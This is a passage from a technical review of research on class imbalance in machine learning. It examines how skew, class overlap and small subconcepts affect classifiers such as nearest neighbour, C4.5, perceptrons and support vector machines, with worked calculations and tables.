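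At *c* = 1, the networks did not appear sensitive to any amount of imbalance, whatever the size of the training set. With more pieces, the gap between skewed and balanced training sets widened until *c* = 4. By then the networks performed badly even on balanced data, so imbalance could reduce their performance less.

The highest ratio in Japkowicz's interval domains is 16:1, which leaves the minority with about 6% of the examples. Later writers have nonetheless repeated the first finding in a strong form. *Foundations of data imbalance and solutions for a data democracy* (2021) says the experiments indicated that even huge imbalance does not affect a domain whose concept is easy to learn. Weiss (2001), in *how to deal with the case where one class is rare*, used the example of 9,900 examples against 100, a much higher ratio of 99:1, and expected most learning programs to predict the majority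 class every time.

The finding is also less precise than it sounds. Japkowicz warned that the results varied widely, and drew the conclusions from general trends in bar charts. At *c* = 1, each test set has only 100 examples, so five runs provide 500 in total.

### How much harm to expect

A simpler classifier shows how large an effect these experiments could have missed. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new example the class of the closest training example. On a line, it therefore puts each boundary halfway between the last training example of one class and the first of the next. Suppose that a minority piece holds *m* training examples and the majority piece beside it holds *n*, all at random positions. Measured in piece widths, the minority example nearest to the true boundary is on average 1/(*m* + 1) away from it. The nearest example of either class is on average 1/(*m* + *n*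 + 1) away. The learned boundary cuts into the minority piece only when the minority's nearest example is the more distant of the two, and then by half the difference. On average the minority piece loses

½ × [1/(*m* + 1) − 1/(*m* + *n* + 1)]

of its width at that boundary. The majority's loss follows from swapping *m* and *n*. Pieces in the middle of the range have two boundaries and lose twice as much.

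| Pieces | Minority examples per piece | Majority examples per piece | Minority missed | Majority missed | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 156 | 156 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 156 | 4.2% | 0.02% | 2.1% |
| 32 | 1 | 10 | 40% | 0.7% | 21% |
| 32 | 10 | 10 | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 32 | 10 | 156 | 8.2% | 0.04% | 4.1% |
| 32 | 156 | 156 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With two pieces, cutting the minority examples from 156 to 10 raises the mean error by about two percentage points, or roughly ten extra mistakes in 500 test examples. A difference that small could easily be missed in noisy bar charts, so the finding for linearly separable domains is as consistent with a small harm as with no harm.

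With 32 pieces, the smallest training set at the highest skew has 16 minority examples after rounding, one for each minority piece. Because each piece has only one example, the classifier misses about 40% of the minority class, even though the classes are still perfectly separate. With ten examples per piece, it misses 8% at a ratio of 16:1.

The ratio has a much weaker effect in this calculation. If each minority piece keeps ten examples while the majority grows from 10 to 156, the share of minority examples the classifier misses rises from 4.2% to 8.2%, but the majority's errors fall almost to zero and the mean error barely changes. Even with unlimited majority examples, the classifier would miss only 8.8% of the minority. In Weiss's case of 9,900 majority examples and 100 minority examples, with one piece for each class, it would miss about 0.5% of the minority.

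### Trees, networks and support vector machines

Other learning programs do not put their boundaries halfway between neighbouring examples, and Japkowicz and Stephen found that sensitivity to imbalance depended on the program. *A Comprehensive Study of the Effect of Class Imbalance* (Potolea and Lemnaru, 2011) summarises their results. The decision-tree program C5.0, the successor to C4.5, was the most sensitive. Multilayer perceptrons were less sensitive and showed a less clear-cut pattern, and support vector machines seemed not to be sensitive at all.

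One would expect the last result on separated data. A support vector machine places its boundary using the training examples closest to it, so adding a thousand majority examples far from the boundary does not move it. A perceptron adjusts its weights to reduce the average error over all the training examples, and at 16:1 the majority class has 94% of the weight in that average.

For trees, the trouble seems to lie in pruning rather than in the search for good cuts, as Elkan's analysis suggests. In the domain with eight pieces, the cut that isolates the minority piece at the end of the range removes 14% of the entropy (C4.5's measure of class mixture) at 1:1 and 19% at 16:1, so skew does not make that cut harder for C4.5 to find. Japkowicz and Stephen argued that unpruned trees do better than pruned ones when the ratio is large. Potolea and Lemnaru checked this on Mushrooms, a real data set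 of 8,124 examples with classes of about equal size. Its classes are very nearly separate, since nearest neighbours, C4.5, support vector machines and perceptrons all reached a recall of 1.00 on it. As they raised the ratio in steps to 100:1, pruned trees fell further behind unpruned ones.

A standard program can do worse under skew even on real data with separated classes. However, the test does not isolate the effect of the ratio, because at 100:1 a set of that size can contain at most 80 minority examples.

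Potolea and Lemnaru also ran six learning methods on 32 real data sets, and the ranking of the methods changed. Perceptrons were again less affected than C4.5 in most groups of data sets, but support vector machines were affected most. On data sets of 2,000 to 5,000 examples with a ratio of at least 9:1 and a complex concept, support vector machines found 4% of the minority examples, compared with 88% for C4.5 and 73% for perceptrons. Potolea and Lemnaru suggest that artificial data always include the examples near the boundary that a support vector machine depends on, while real data may lack them.

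Other explanations are at least as plausible. Most real classes overlap, and when they do, even the Bayes classifier finds a smaller share of the minority class as skew grows. Potolea and Lemnaru also left all six methods at their default settings, so poor settings could account for some of the damage. Their results therefore do not refute the finding on separated classes, but they show that a learner's ability to handle skew on artificial data is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

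Potolea and Lemnaru's results also cast some doubt on complexity as a predictor. Among data sets with fewer than 400 examples and ratios below 9:1, all six methods had higher recall on the complex concepts than on the simple ones. But Potolea and Lemnaru followed Japkowicz and Stephen in measuring complexity as the logarithm of the number of leaves in a C4.5 tree, which depends partly on how the tree is learned. Pruning can cut the tree back to a few leaves and make a hard problem look simple. In the interval domains, by contrast, the experimenter sets the complexity beforehand.

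### Did the size of the training set matter?

The two papers seem to conflict on this point. In 2000 Japkowicz found that training set size did not appear to affect the gap in error between balanced and imbalanced data, and inferred that imbalance is a "relative problem", meaning that it depends on the proportion of the classes and not on the number of examples. Japkowicz adds in a footnote that too small a class is harmful in itself, but treats this as a separate issue.

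According to Potolea and Lemnaru, the 2002 paper also called imbalance a relative problem, but in a different sense. The harm now depended on the imbalance ratio, the complexity of the concept, the classifier and the overall size of the training set, which had previously been considered irrelevant.

The change of learner may explain much of this. The 2000 paper tested only perceptrons, with at most 16 hidden units. Each unit contributes roughly one step to the network's output, so such a network has difficulty tracing 31 boundaries however many examples it is trained on. A decision tree can add splits for as long as the data support them, so it is more likely to be limited by data than by capacity. The nearest-neighbour classifier has no capacity limit, and training-set size matters a great deal for it. With 32 pieces, the gap in mean error between class ratios of 1:1 and 16:1 is about 16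 percentage points for the smallest training set and 4 points for the largest.

The way Japkowicz chose the networks could also have obscured an effect of size. Picking the best of four network sizes after seeing the results lowers the reported error, and may lower it more in some domains than in others.

Even if the gap in error between 16:1 and 1:1 training sets really were constant, it would not show that only the proportion matters. Going from 16:1 to 1:1 raises the number of minority examples about sixteenfold in both the smallest training sets (from 10 to 156) and the largest (from 156 to 2,500). Suppose the ratio has no effect, and the error is 30% with 10 minority examples, 20% with 156 and 10% with 2,500. The gap would still be ten points at both sizes.

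### The ratio or the number of examples?

A minority class can be rare in number (absolute rarity) or only as a share of the data (relative rarity). In Weiss's example, a class that makes up 1% of the data is rare in both senses when the dataset has one thousand examples, but only relatively rare when it has ten million.

Weiss argues that absolute and relative rarity both do harm, in different ways. Absolute rarity leaves too few examples to locate a subconcept's boundaries reliably. Relative rarity makes patterns hard to find. Many programs search greedily, judging one condition at a time, and a rare pattern may show up only when several conditions hold together. In Weiss's shopping example, people who buy a food processor may often buy a cooking pan with it, but supermarkets sell few of either. A frequency threshold low enough to detect this pair will also let through an enormous number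 of chance pairings. The interval domains have only one feature, so they hardly test whether relative rarity does harm in this way.

Many experiments change the class ratio and the number of minority examples together. Weiss and Provost did so because they wanted to know which mixture of classes to buy when a budget fixes the total number of examples.

The interval domains allow a comparison that holds the number of minority examples fixed while the class ratio changes, although Japkowicz did not report it. The number of minority examples depends on *s* + *i*, so five combinations of size and imbalance share the same number. The smallest balanced training set has 156 examples of each class, and the largest set at 16:1 has 156 minority examples and 2,500 majority examples. Ghosh, Bellinger and colleagues (2021) reran the domains with deeper networks in *On the combined effect of class imbalance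 and concept complexity*. At *c* = 2, a network with five hidden layers did almost perfectly in both cases, so the sixteenfold change in the ratio did no visible harm.

Experiments on support vector machines gave similar results. In *Overlap versus Imbalance*, Denil and Trappenberg found that even when 95% of examples belonged to the majority class, the imbalance barely affected performance if the classes were separated and the training set was large. *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance* (2011) attributes the poorer performance with small training sets to a shortage of minority examples.

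The second half of the 2000 paper, however, has the strongest evidence that imbalance can cause harm by itself. Japkowicz randomly discarded majority examples until the classes were equal, then retrained the perceptrons. The networks generally improved, especially above *c* = 2, although they had less data in total. The minority examples stayed the same, so a shortage of them cannot account for the improvement. The ratio itself had harmed these networks, even though the classes did not overlap.

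This probably happens because a network too simple to trace every boundary blurs the classes together, as if they overlapped in the data. Suppose a network trained on balanced data gives a point in a minority piece a 0.8 probability of belonging to the minority, or odds of 4:1. If the majority instead outnumbers the minority 16:1, Bayes' rule divides those odds by 16, which gives 1:4, or a probability of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the point is now classified as majority instead of minority. Japkowicz kept the threshold at 0.5 throughout. Lowering it to the minority's share of the training data might have worked as well as discarding examples. If so, the harm came from the threshold rather than from what the networks had learned.

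A fuller experiment could settle this with eight pieces, where balanced networks still do acceptably. In one series of training sets, the minority would stay at 156 examples, or 39 in each minority piece, while the majority grew from 156 to 2,500. In a second series, the ratio would stay at 16:1 while the minority grew from 10 examples to 156. A nearest-neighbour classifier's mean error would stay near 1% in the first series and fall from about 14% to 1% in the second. If a network's error rose in the first series, its AUC would show whether the extra majority examples had damaged the ranking or only made the threshold unsuitable.

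In both series, every minority subconcept would still have the same number of examples, as in Japkowicz's design. Japkowicz called this a "balanced imbalance" and left uneven subconcepts for later work. A real minority class of 156 examples might have 150 in one subconcept and two in each of three others, and the total would then be of little use in predicting whether a classifier could find the small ones.

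## How much of the damage comes from class overlap?

Japkowicz kept the classes apart in the interval domains, but most real classes overlap. Between 2004 and 2011, three groups of researchers built artificial data with controlled class overlap. *On the joint effect of class imbalance and overlap* concludes from this work that overlap makes classification harder than imbalance does. Because the researchers chose the distributions, we can calculate how well the best possible classifier would score on the same data. Much of the damage they reported turns out to be unavoidable, but the learning program caused some of it.

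### Two Gaussian clusters

Prati, Batista and Monard published the first of these experiments in 2004, and Prati's *Novas aborgagens em aprendizado de máquina para a geração de regras* (2006) describes it in full. Each data set had 10,000 examples with five features, and each class formed one Gaussian cluster with variance 1 in every feature. They varied the minority share over fifteen values from 1% to 50%, and the distance between the cluster centres over ten values from 0 to 9. The only learning program they used was C4.5, which they modified to output probabilities. They measured AUC by ten-fold cross-validation, training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth, until every tenth had served as the test set.

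The stated distance is easy to misread because it applies to each feature separately. One unit shifts the mean of each of the five features by one standard deviation, so the straight-line distance between the centres is √5, or about 2.24, times the stated figure. Prati gives a theoretical AUC of 94.31% for a distance of 1, which is correct for a straight-line distance of 2.24, whereas a straight-line distance of 1 would give 76%.

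The classes therefore overlap much less than the stated distances suggest. With balanced classes, the best possible classifier would mislabel 13% of examples at a distance of 1, 1.3% at 2, and 0.04% at 3. There is practically no overlap from 3 to 9, and at 0 there is nothing to learn. Only two of the ten distances, 1 and 2, are of much use for studying how overlap and skew combine.

Santos, Abreu and colleagues (2021), in *Appendix*, quote these AUC figures from the 2004 paper:

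| Distance per feature | Perfect classifier, any ratio | C4.5 at 4:1 | C4.5 at 9:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 91% | 87% |
| 3 | above 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |

At a distance of 2, C4.5 kept an AUC above 90% even when only 1% of examples were positive. At distances above 3, Prati found no statistically significant differences at any minority share. In a later experiment with a distance of 0.5 and 15% positives, AUC was below 65%, although the best possible classifier would reach 78.5%.

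Skew therefore worsened the trees' ranking when the classes overlapped but barely changed it when they did not. A perfect classifier has the same AUC at every class ratio, so the drop from 91% to 87% means the trees learned less well.

Even at 99:1, the data contained enough information to learn the class boundary, but C4.5 did not extract it. The total stays at 10,000, so the minority shrinks from 2,000 examples at 4:1 to 1,000 at 9:1 and 100 at 99:1. These numbers are large for a problem with five features. A classifier that averages the examples in each class and scores along the line between the averages would lose only about 0.1 percentage points of AUC with 90 minority examples to learn from. A tree such as C4.5's has to approximate a slanting boundary in five dimensions with many small boxes, and each box needs minority examples of its own.

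Another of Prati's results supports this explanation. When SMOTE balanced the training data by interpolating between minority examples, AUC hardly varied with the original minority share. SMOTE adds no new observations, but it relies on the assumption that the space between neighbouring minority examples also belongs to the minority, which suits a class with a single cluster.

Prati attributes the interaction between imbalance and overlap to misplaced boundaries. A small sample gives a poor estimate of the minority's distribution, which puts the boundary in the wrong place, and this causes more errors when many examples lie near the boundary. An example in the thesis uses one feature, with class means 1 or 4 apart. If the boundary lies 0.25 too close to the minority mean, the share of minority examples missed rises by 9 percentage points when the means are 1 apart, but by less than 2 points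 when they are 4 apart.

If the distributions are known, skew doesn't change how the best classifier ranks examples, but it does move the boundary that minimises errors. The thesis is therefore only partly right when it also states that skew leaves the best classifier unchanged. At a distance of 1 per feature, the Bayes classifier's recall falls from 87% at 1:1 to 17% at 99:1. If Prati, Batista and Monard had reported recall at a threshold of 0.5, they would have seen a much larger effect of skew, and C4.5 would have caused only part of it.

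### Rectangles that slide over each other

García and colleagues used simpler shapes in four papers from 2006 to 2008. *Analysing the Footprint of Classifiers in Overlapped and Imbalanced Contexts* (Mercier, Santos and colleagues, 2018) gives the exact geometry. The data lie in a square with sides of length 100. The minority class has 100 examples spread evenly over the right half, and the majority class has 400 spread evenly over a rectangle of the same size. This rectangle starts in the left half and moves right in steps of 10 until it covers the minority class. The class ratio stays at 4:1 while the overlap rises from 0% to 100%.

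In the shared area, majority examples outnumber minority examples by four to one, so a classifier that minimises error labels everything there as majority. It finds only the minority examples outside that area, so its minority recall is 40% at 60% overlap. For a nearest-neighbour classifier, the closest training example in the shared area belongs to the minority one time in five, so it should find about a fifth of the minority examples there.

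Santos and colleagues collected the approximate recalls that García and colleagues reported. The "other learners" in the table are multilayer perceptrons, C4.5, naive Bayes and radial basis function networks (neural networks whose units respond to an example's distance from a central point).

| Overlap | Error-minimising rule | Other learners, reported | Nearest neighbour, calculated | Nearest neighbour, reported | Support vector machine, reported |
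|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 40% | 52% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 36% | 30% | 0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 0% |

The four other learners did about as well as the error-minimising rule. Their recall fell to zero, but no classifier could have made fewer errors overall, so these results are not evidence that overlap impaired their learning. The support vector machine, by contrast, found none of the minority at 60% overlap, although 40% of the minority lay where there were no majority examples and so could have been classified correctly despite the overlap.

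The nearest-neighbour classifier found more minority examples than the other classifiers because it labelled more examples as minority, including majority ones. At 100% overlap, the features carry no information about the class. The classifier's recall there was 20% and its specificity 80%, the same as would result from labelling a random fifth of all examples as minority. Using more neighbours removes this apparent advantage. With nine neighbours, the calculated recall at full overlap is 2% and the specificity 98%, and García and colleagues found that specificity stayed near 100%.

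### When the minority dominates the overlap

In the experiments so far, the class ratio inside the shared area equals the ratio in the whole data set. García and colleagues then varied the ratio inside the shared area while keeping the overall ratio at 4:1. They spread the 400 majority examples over the entire square and packed the 100 minority examples into a strip along its right edge. A strip 25 units wide also contains 100 majority examples, so the classes are balanced there. A narrower strip contains fewer majority examples, so the minority class outnumbers the majority class inside it.

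| Strip | Majority examples inside | Recall of the error-minimising rule | Nearest neighbour, calculated | Support vector machine, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 to 100 | 100 | any (a tie) | 50% | 0% |
| 80 to 100 | 80 | 100% | 56% | 0% |
| 85 to 100 | 60 | 100% | 63% | 20% |
| 90 to 100 | 40 | 100% | 71% | 90% |
| 95 to 100 | 20 | 100% | 83% | 100% |

According to Santos and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour classifier's recall rose from about 40% to 80%, close to the calculated figures. C4.5's recall was about 40% in the widest strip, where the classes tie, and soon reached 100% as the strip narrowed, while its specificity rose from about 80% to 95%. The error-minimising rule assigns the strip to the minority class and mislabels every majority example inside it, so its specificity also rises as the strip narrows, from 80% in the second row to 95% in the last.

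In these data, C4.5 found the whole minority class even though the majority outnumbered it 4:1 overall. It could do so because the posterior odds at a point equal the expected ratio of minority to majority examples near it. The overall ratio affects a decision only through this local ratio, and a class that is rare overall can still be the more common one in a particular region.

García and colleagues also tried a harder case, with an overall ratio of 50:1 and concentric circles instead of squares. The minority again dominated the overlap. The nearest-neighbour classifier, the radial basis function network and C4.5 had similar recall to the 4:1 case, except that C4.5 found only about 10% of the minority when the classes were locally balanced. In every configuration, however, the perceptron found no minority examples and naive Bayes found all of them. So even if the correct prediction depends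 on the local ratio, a particular learner may not respond to that ratio.

Mercier and colleagues object that García and colleagues never defined the amount of overlap in these data. If overlap means a region where both classes are about equally common, narrowing the strip reduces the overlap, so higher recall is unsurprising. The objection has some force because the strip's width and the class ratio inside it change together, but the calculation separates their effects. The whole minority class lies inside the strip at every width, so the nearest-neighbour classifier's recall equals the minority's share of the examples inside. The width therefore affects expected recall only by changing how many majority examples fall inside.

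### Why learners respond differently

García and colleagues distinguished local learners, which decide from a few nearby examples, from global learners, which fit one model to all the data. *On the joint effect of class imbalance and overlap* summarises their finding that global learners are better at recognising whichever class is more common in the overlap, while local learners are better at recognising the other class.

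Suppose 80% of the examples in a shared region belong to the majority. A good global learner labels the entire region as majority and classifies 80% of the examples there correctly. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts "majority" at a random 80% of the points, so it is right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. It finds a fifth of the minority examples in the region because it copies the random pattern of the training labels. If the minority is the more common class in the region, copying that pattern makes it miss minority examples that a global learner would find.

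This also qualifies the review's explanation that local learners avoid a bias towards the majority. Where the classes are inseparable, that bias minimises errors. Lowering the threshold raises recall in a more controlled way than relying on chance variation in the training sample.

A global learner can also treat separable classes as if they overlapped. Mercier and colleagues tested seven classifiers on 1,500 examples, with class ratios from 1:1 to 10:1 and between 2 and 40 features. One was Fisher's linear discriminant, which separates the classes with a single straight boundary. On a clover-shaped minority class, with two features and no deliberately placed borderline examples, the discriminant found 48% of the minority at 1:1 and none at 4:1, 6:1 or 10:1. A multilayer perceptron, which can draw curved boundaries, found 99%, 93%, 91% and 79% at the same ratios. The linear discriminant cannot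 separate the clover from its surroundings, so it assigns everything to the more common class.

### Do the two effects add up?

None of these experiments formally tested whether overlap and imbalance interact. Denil and Trappenberg designed one to do so, using support vector machines. They divided a square into four vertical bands, alternating between the two classes, and let neighbouring bands spread into each other. Their overlap parameter, µ, is 0 when the classes are separate and 1 when both are uniform over the whole square. Their imbalance parameter, α, is the majority's share of the examples and runs from 0.5 to 0.95. Training sets ranged from 25 to 6,400 examples, and at each size they varied α without changing the total number of examples.

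If the two factors act independently, performance is the sum of a function of µ and a function of α. The score for any combination then follows from experiments that vary one factor at a time:

predicted score (µ, α) = score (µ, 0.5) + score (0, α) − score (0, 0.5).

Denil and Trappenberg raised µ from 0 to 1 and α from 0.5 to 0.95 together, and compared the observed scores with this prediction. When the training set was large, a *t*-test rejected independence at the 99% level for most combinations. With 25 examples, there was no strong evidence against independence. They acknowledge that this does not show that the factors are independent in small samples. At α = 0.95, a training set of 25 has about one minority example, so the classifier does badly with or without overlap.

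With large training sets, where imbalance alone did little harm, overlap alone lowered the F1-score steadily from nearly 1 to about 0.5. The two together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. Performance fell sharply beyond roughly µ = 0.6 and α = 0.78, a ratio of about 3.5:1, and the position of this break hardly changed with the size of the training set. (Santos and colleagues swap the two values and put the break at a ratio of 1.5:1.)

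Denil and Trappenberg also conclude that overlap by itself is a much more serious problem than imbalance. The comparison is uneven, because the features contain no information about the class at an overlap level of µ = 1, while an imbalance level of α = 0.95 still leaves 320 minority examples in the largest training set.

### Is the break a sign of overfitting?

Denil and Trappenberg measured the complexity of support vector machines by counting their support vectors, the training examples that determine the boundary. The best possible boundary is equally simple at every level of overlap, but the machines kept far more support vectors as overlap grew. When overlap and imbalance increased together, the number of support vectors peaked near the break in performance. They concluded that the break came from a systematic weakness of the support vector machine rather than from the data.

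The follow-up paper, *A Characterization of the Combined Effects of Overlap and Imbalance*, reports a "covert" form of overfitting that common limits on model complexity do not prevent. A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data. The earlier results suggest how this could go unnoticed, because when classes overlapped but were balanced, the models became needlessly complex but still scored about as well as an optimal classifier.

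One way to test whether overfitting could explain the break is to work out how a perfect classifier would score. Suppose a share µ of each class lies where both classes are equally dense. If the classes are balanced and the classifier guesses in this shared region, F1 is 1 − µ/2, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.5 as µ rises from 0 to 1. This matches the observed effect of overlap alone.

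Once the majority has more than half of the examples, the error-minimising rule gives the shared region to the majority. Recall is then 1 − µ and precision is 1, so

F1 = 2(1 − µ)/(2 − µ).

The opposite extreme is a classifier that memorises its training data, as the nearest-neighbour classifier does. In the shared region it predicts each class as often as that class occurs there, so its false alarms and misses are equally common and its F1 is 1 − µα. The table applies these formulas to the path along which Denil and Trappenberg raised both factors.

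| Overlap µ | Majority share α | F1 with overlap alone | F1 with both, error-minimising rule | F1 with both, memorising classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Imbalance has no effect on a perfect classifier when the classes don't overlap, so if imbalance and overlap acted independently, F1 would match the third column. The actual F1 is lower, by 0.13 at µ = 0.6 and by 0.27 at µ = 0.8. The two therefore interact even when there is no learning and no overfitting. Changing the scale, for instance by taking logarithms of F1, would not remove the interaction, because imbalance would still have a clear effect only when the classes overlap.

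Choosing the threshold to maximize F1 would not remove the interaction either. At µ = 0.8 and α = 0.86, F1 is 0.29 if the classifier assigns the shared region to the minority class and 0.33 if it assigns the region to the majority class. With balanced classes and the same overlap, the best F1 is 0.71.

Along this path, memorising lowers F1 by at most about 0.03, and at complete overlap it raises F1 slightly (last two columns). Overfitting inside the shared region is therefore too weak to explain the break. It also tends not to show up in F1. At µ = 0.4 and α = 0.6, for example, the memorising classifier makes more errors than the error-minimising rule (19.2% against 16%) but has a slightly higher F1 (0.76 against 0.75).

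The number of support vectors has a similar explanation. In a support vector machine that tolerates some errors, every misclassified training example becomes a support vector. Even the error-minimising rule misclassifies a share (1 − α)µ of all examples. Along Denil and Trappenberg's path, this share rises to a maximum of 13.9% at µ = 0.56 and α = 0.75, close to where they found the peak in support vectors, then falls to 5% at the end. For a given amount of overlap and skew, the unavoidable error rate stays the same as the training set grows, so it is unsurprising that the proportion of support vectors stays constant too.

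The effect's insensitivity to sample size doesn't point to a flaw in the support vector machine either, because no amount of data can lift a classifier above the best attainable score. The 2010 paper's abstract says that more training data can worsen performance when classes overlap, and *On the joint effect of class imbalance and overlap* repeats this. But in the 2010 paper itself, Denil and Trappenberg report that more data reduced the loss from overlap alone, and that performance beyond the break was poor at every sample size. More data did increase the number of support vectors, but that doesn't mean the predictions got worse.

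A weakness of the machine may still explain some of the loss in F1. The perfect classifier's F1 falls faster and faster until it reaches zero at µ = 1, while the observed F1 starts to fall more slowly after about µ = 0.6. The machine could produce that curve by labelling minority examples outside the shared region as majority, as García and colleagues' machine did at 60% overlap and 80% majority. It could also do so by labelling the shared region inconsistently when skew is slight and assigning all of it to the majority only when skew is strong.

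Denil and Trappenberg compared their results for overlap alone with an optimal classifier, but they compared the combined results only with what they would expect if overlap and imbalance acted independently. Comparing the combined results with the fourth column of the table would show how much of the drop the machine caused. Fixed settings could also have contributed to the drop. Denil and Trappenberg tuned the machine on a few data sets, found that the best settings varied little, and used the same values throughout.

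### The interaction depends on the measure

The combination of overlap and imbalance can look harmful, harmless or even beneficial for the same perfect classifier, depending on the measure. The next table shows that classifier's results on several measures when 60% of each class lies in the shared region.

| Measure | No overlap, any ratio | Overlap, balanced classes | Overlap, 78% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
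| Recall | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| F1-score | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| G-mean | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Mean of recall and specificity | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Accuracy | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Imbalance lowers none of the measures when the classes are separate, but overlap lowers all of them even when the classes are balanced. Adding imbalance to overlapping classes lowers recall, F1 and G-mean further, leaves AUC and the mean of recall and specificity unchanged, and raises accuracy.

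Prati, Batista and Monard's result is therefore the best evidence here that overlap and skew together impair learning. As the imbalance rose from 4:1 to 9:1, C4.5's AUC fell by about four percentage points at the smaller distance between the classes and by a fraction of a point at the larger one. García and colleagues' support vector machine also supports this, because it missed minority examples outside the overlap.

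*On the joint effect of class imbalance and overlap* goes further and says that imbalance does not affect classification at any ratio if the data have no other complications. It cites the 2004 experiment and García and colleagues' 2006 paper. The 2006 paper cannot support the claim about ratios because its artificial data always had a ratio of 4:1. The 2004 experiment went up to 99:1, but its 100 minority examples formed a single compact cluster, which is easy to learn. If those examples had been split among several small clusters, each might have had too few for a learner to detect it, even with no overlap.

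## Do small subgroups within the minority class account for the errors?

The artificial data in the experiments so far gave the minority class either a single cluster or several subconcepts of equal size. Real minority classes are often less even. The nearest-neighbour calculation for the interval domains shows how much this unevenness could matter. In this example, the minority has 156 training examples in four pieces, separated by four majority pieces. In one version, each minority piece has 39 examples, and in the other, one piece has 150 and the other three have two each. The table gives the share of minority examples missed, ignoring the ends of the range.

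| Minority pieces | Ratio | Missed in large piece | Missed in small pieces | Missed overall, pieces tested equally | Missed overall, tested in training proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39, 39, 39, 39 | 1:1 | – | – | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 39, 39, 39, 39 | 16:1 | – | – | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 150, 2, 2, 2 | 1:1 | 0.1% | 31% | 23% | 1.3% |
| 150, 2, 2, 2 | 16:1 | 0.5% | 33% | 25% | 1.8% |

When the test set has the same number of examples from every subconcept, training on subconcepts of uneven size raises the miss rate from about 1% to 23%, even though the classes are balanced and perfectly separate. Raising the class ratio to 16:1 adds only one or two percentage points. But if the test examples follow the training proportions, the classifier trained on uneven subconcepts misses just 1.3%, because few test examples come from the small subconcepts. About 90% of those misses still occur there. Small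 subconcepts can therefore account for most of a classifier's errors while adding few errors overall.

### From a rare subconcept to a small disjunct

A decision tree is equivalent to a list of rules joined by "or", one for each leaf, and each rule is called a disjunct. Weiss, in *The Impact of Small Disjuncts on Classifier Learning*, defines a disjunct's size as the number of training examples it classifies correctly. In the pump example, a leaf that predicts "faulty" for the eight pumps with leaking seals has a size of at most eight, unless it also covers some of the pumps with worn bearings.

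In 1989, Holte, Acker and Porter analysed two data sets and found that small disjuncts had much higher error rates than large ones.

A leaf's accuracy is hard to estimate from a few training examples. A leaf with a true error rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*) still has a one-in-twenty chance of classifying *k* examples without a mistake. That error rate is 78% for two examples, 31% for eight and 3% for a hundred. The learning program also searches through many possible leaves and keeps the pure ones, so some of them are pure only by luck.

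The class frequencies among nearby training examples also help to estimate a leaf's accuracy. According to Weiss, Quinlan proposed a correction in 1991 that uses the class frequencies among training examples that fail at most one of the disjunct's conditions. A similar but simpler correction adds two imaginary examples to each leaf, divided between the classes in the same proportions as the nearby examples. If 95% of those belong to the majority, a majority leaf with three correct examples out of three has an estimated accuracy of (3 + 1.9)/5 = 98%, while a minority leaf with the same record has (3 + 0.1)/5 = 62%. Quinlan's method predicted error rates better than the uncorrected training record did, most clearly when the classes were skewed.

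Holte and colleagues blamed the "maximum generality" bias of many programs, which use the fewest conditions that will separate the training examples. For the leaking seals, such a rule might extend the leaf from the cluster to the edge of the sheet, across an area with no training examples. This bias suits large disjuncts, because many examples constrain their boundaries, but it may make a small disjunct cover a large area that belongs to the other class.

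To test the idea, Holte and colleagues applied the opposite bias to small disjuncts by adding every condition that all of a disjunct's training examples satisfied. The new disjuncts had much lower error rates but covered fewer cases. The cases they no longer covered went to the large disjuncts, which then made more errors, so the overall error rate hardly changed. Such specific rules lose coverage because a few examples usually span only part of their cluster. If eight examples lie at random in a rectangular cluster, the smallest box around them covers on average (7/9)², or 60%, of the cluster. With 100 examples, it covers 96%. Deleting small disjuncts did not help either, because the examples they had covered were then even more likely to be misclassified.

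Decision trees also split the data as they grow. The program chooses each cut using only the examples in that branch, so a cut that passes through the leaking seals could leave four on either side, too few to guide further cuts. C4.5 makes this worse for features with named categories because it creates a branch for every possible category, even if no training example in that part of the tree belongs to it. These empty branches are disjuncts of size 0.

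### What pruning does to them

Pruning can remove a small disjunct after the tree has found it. C4.5 decides what to prune by comparing pessimistic estimates of future errors. For a leaf that classifies all *N* of its training examples correctly, the default estimate is *N*(1 − 0.25^(1/*N*)) errors, which is about 1.4 when *N* is large.

Suppose that a small group of faulty pumps lies in the middle of a large number of working ones. The tree needs four cuts to box the group in, which leave four majority leaves around the box. C4.5 estimates a total of about 6.7 errors for these five leaves. If the group has four pumps, merging all the leaves into one majority leaf lowers the estimate to about 6.2, so C4.5 removes the box. If the group has five pumps, merging raises the estimate to about 7.3, so C4.5 keeps the box.

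As long as the surrounding leaves are large, this result does not depend on the number of working pumps. The penalty comes from the small absolute number of examples in a subconcept. Potolea and Lemnaru found that pruned trees fell further behind unpruned ones as the imbalance ratio rose, but their minority class was also shrinking, so a penalty of this kind could have contributed.

Pruning is useful because many small disjuncts reflect chance patterns or wrong labels. But it removes so many small disjuncts that researchers who study them usually turn it off, and most of Weiss's results come from unpruned classifiers.

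### Error concentration

Weiss's error concentration measures how far a classifier's errors gather in its small disjuncts. Weiss sorts the disjuncts from smallest to largest and plots the cumulative share of all errors (vertical axis) against the cumulative share of all correctly classified test examples (horizontal axis). If errors are equally common in disjuncts of every size, the curve is a diagonal line. Error concentration is the fraction of the area above the diagonal that lies below the curve. It is +1 if the smallest disjuncts contain all the errors and no correctly classified examples, 0 if the curve follows the diagonal, and −1 if the largest disjuncts contain all the errors.

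For example, take a classifier with three disjuncts.

| Disjunct size | Correct test examples | Errors | Cumulative share correct | Cumulative share of errors |
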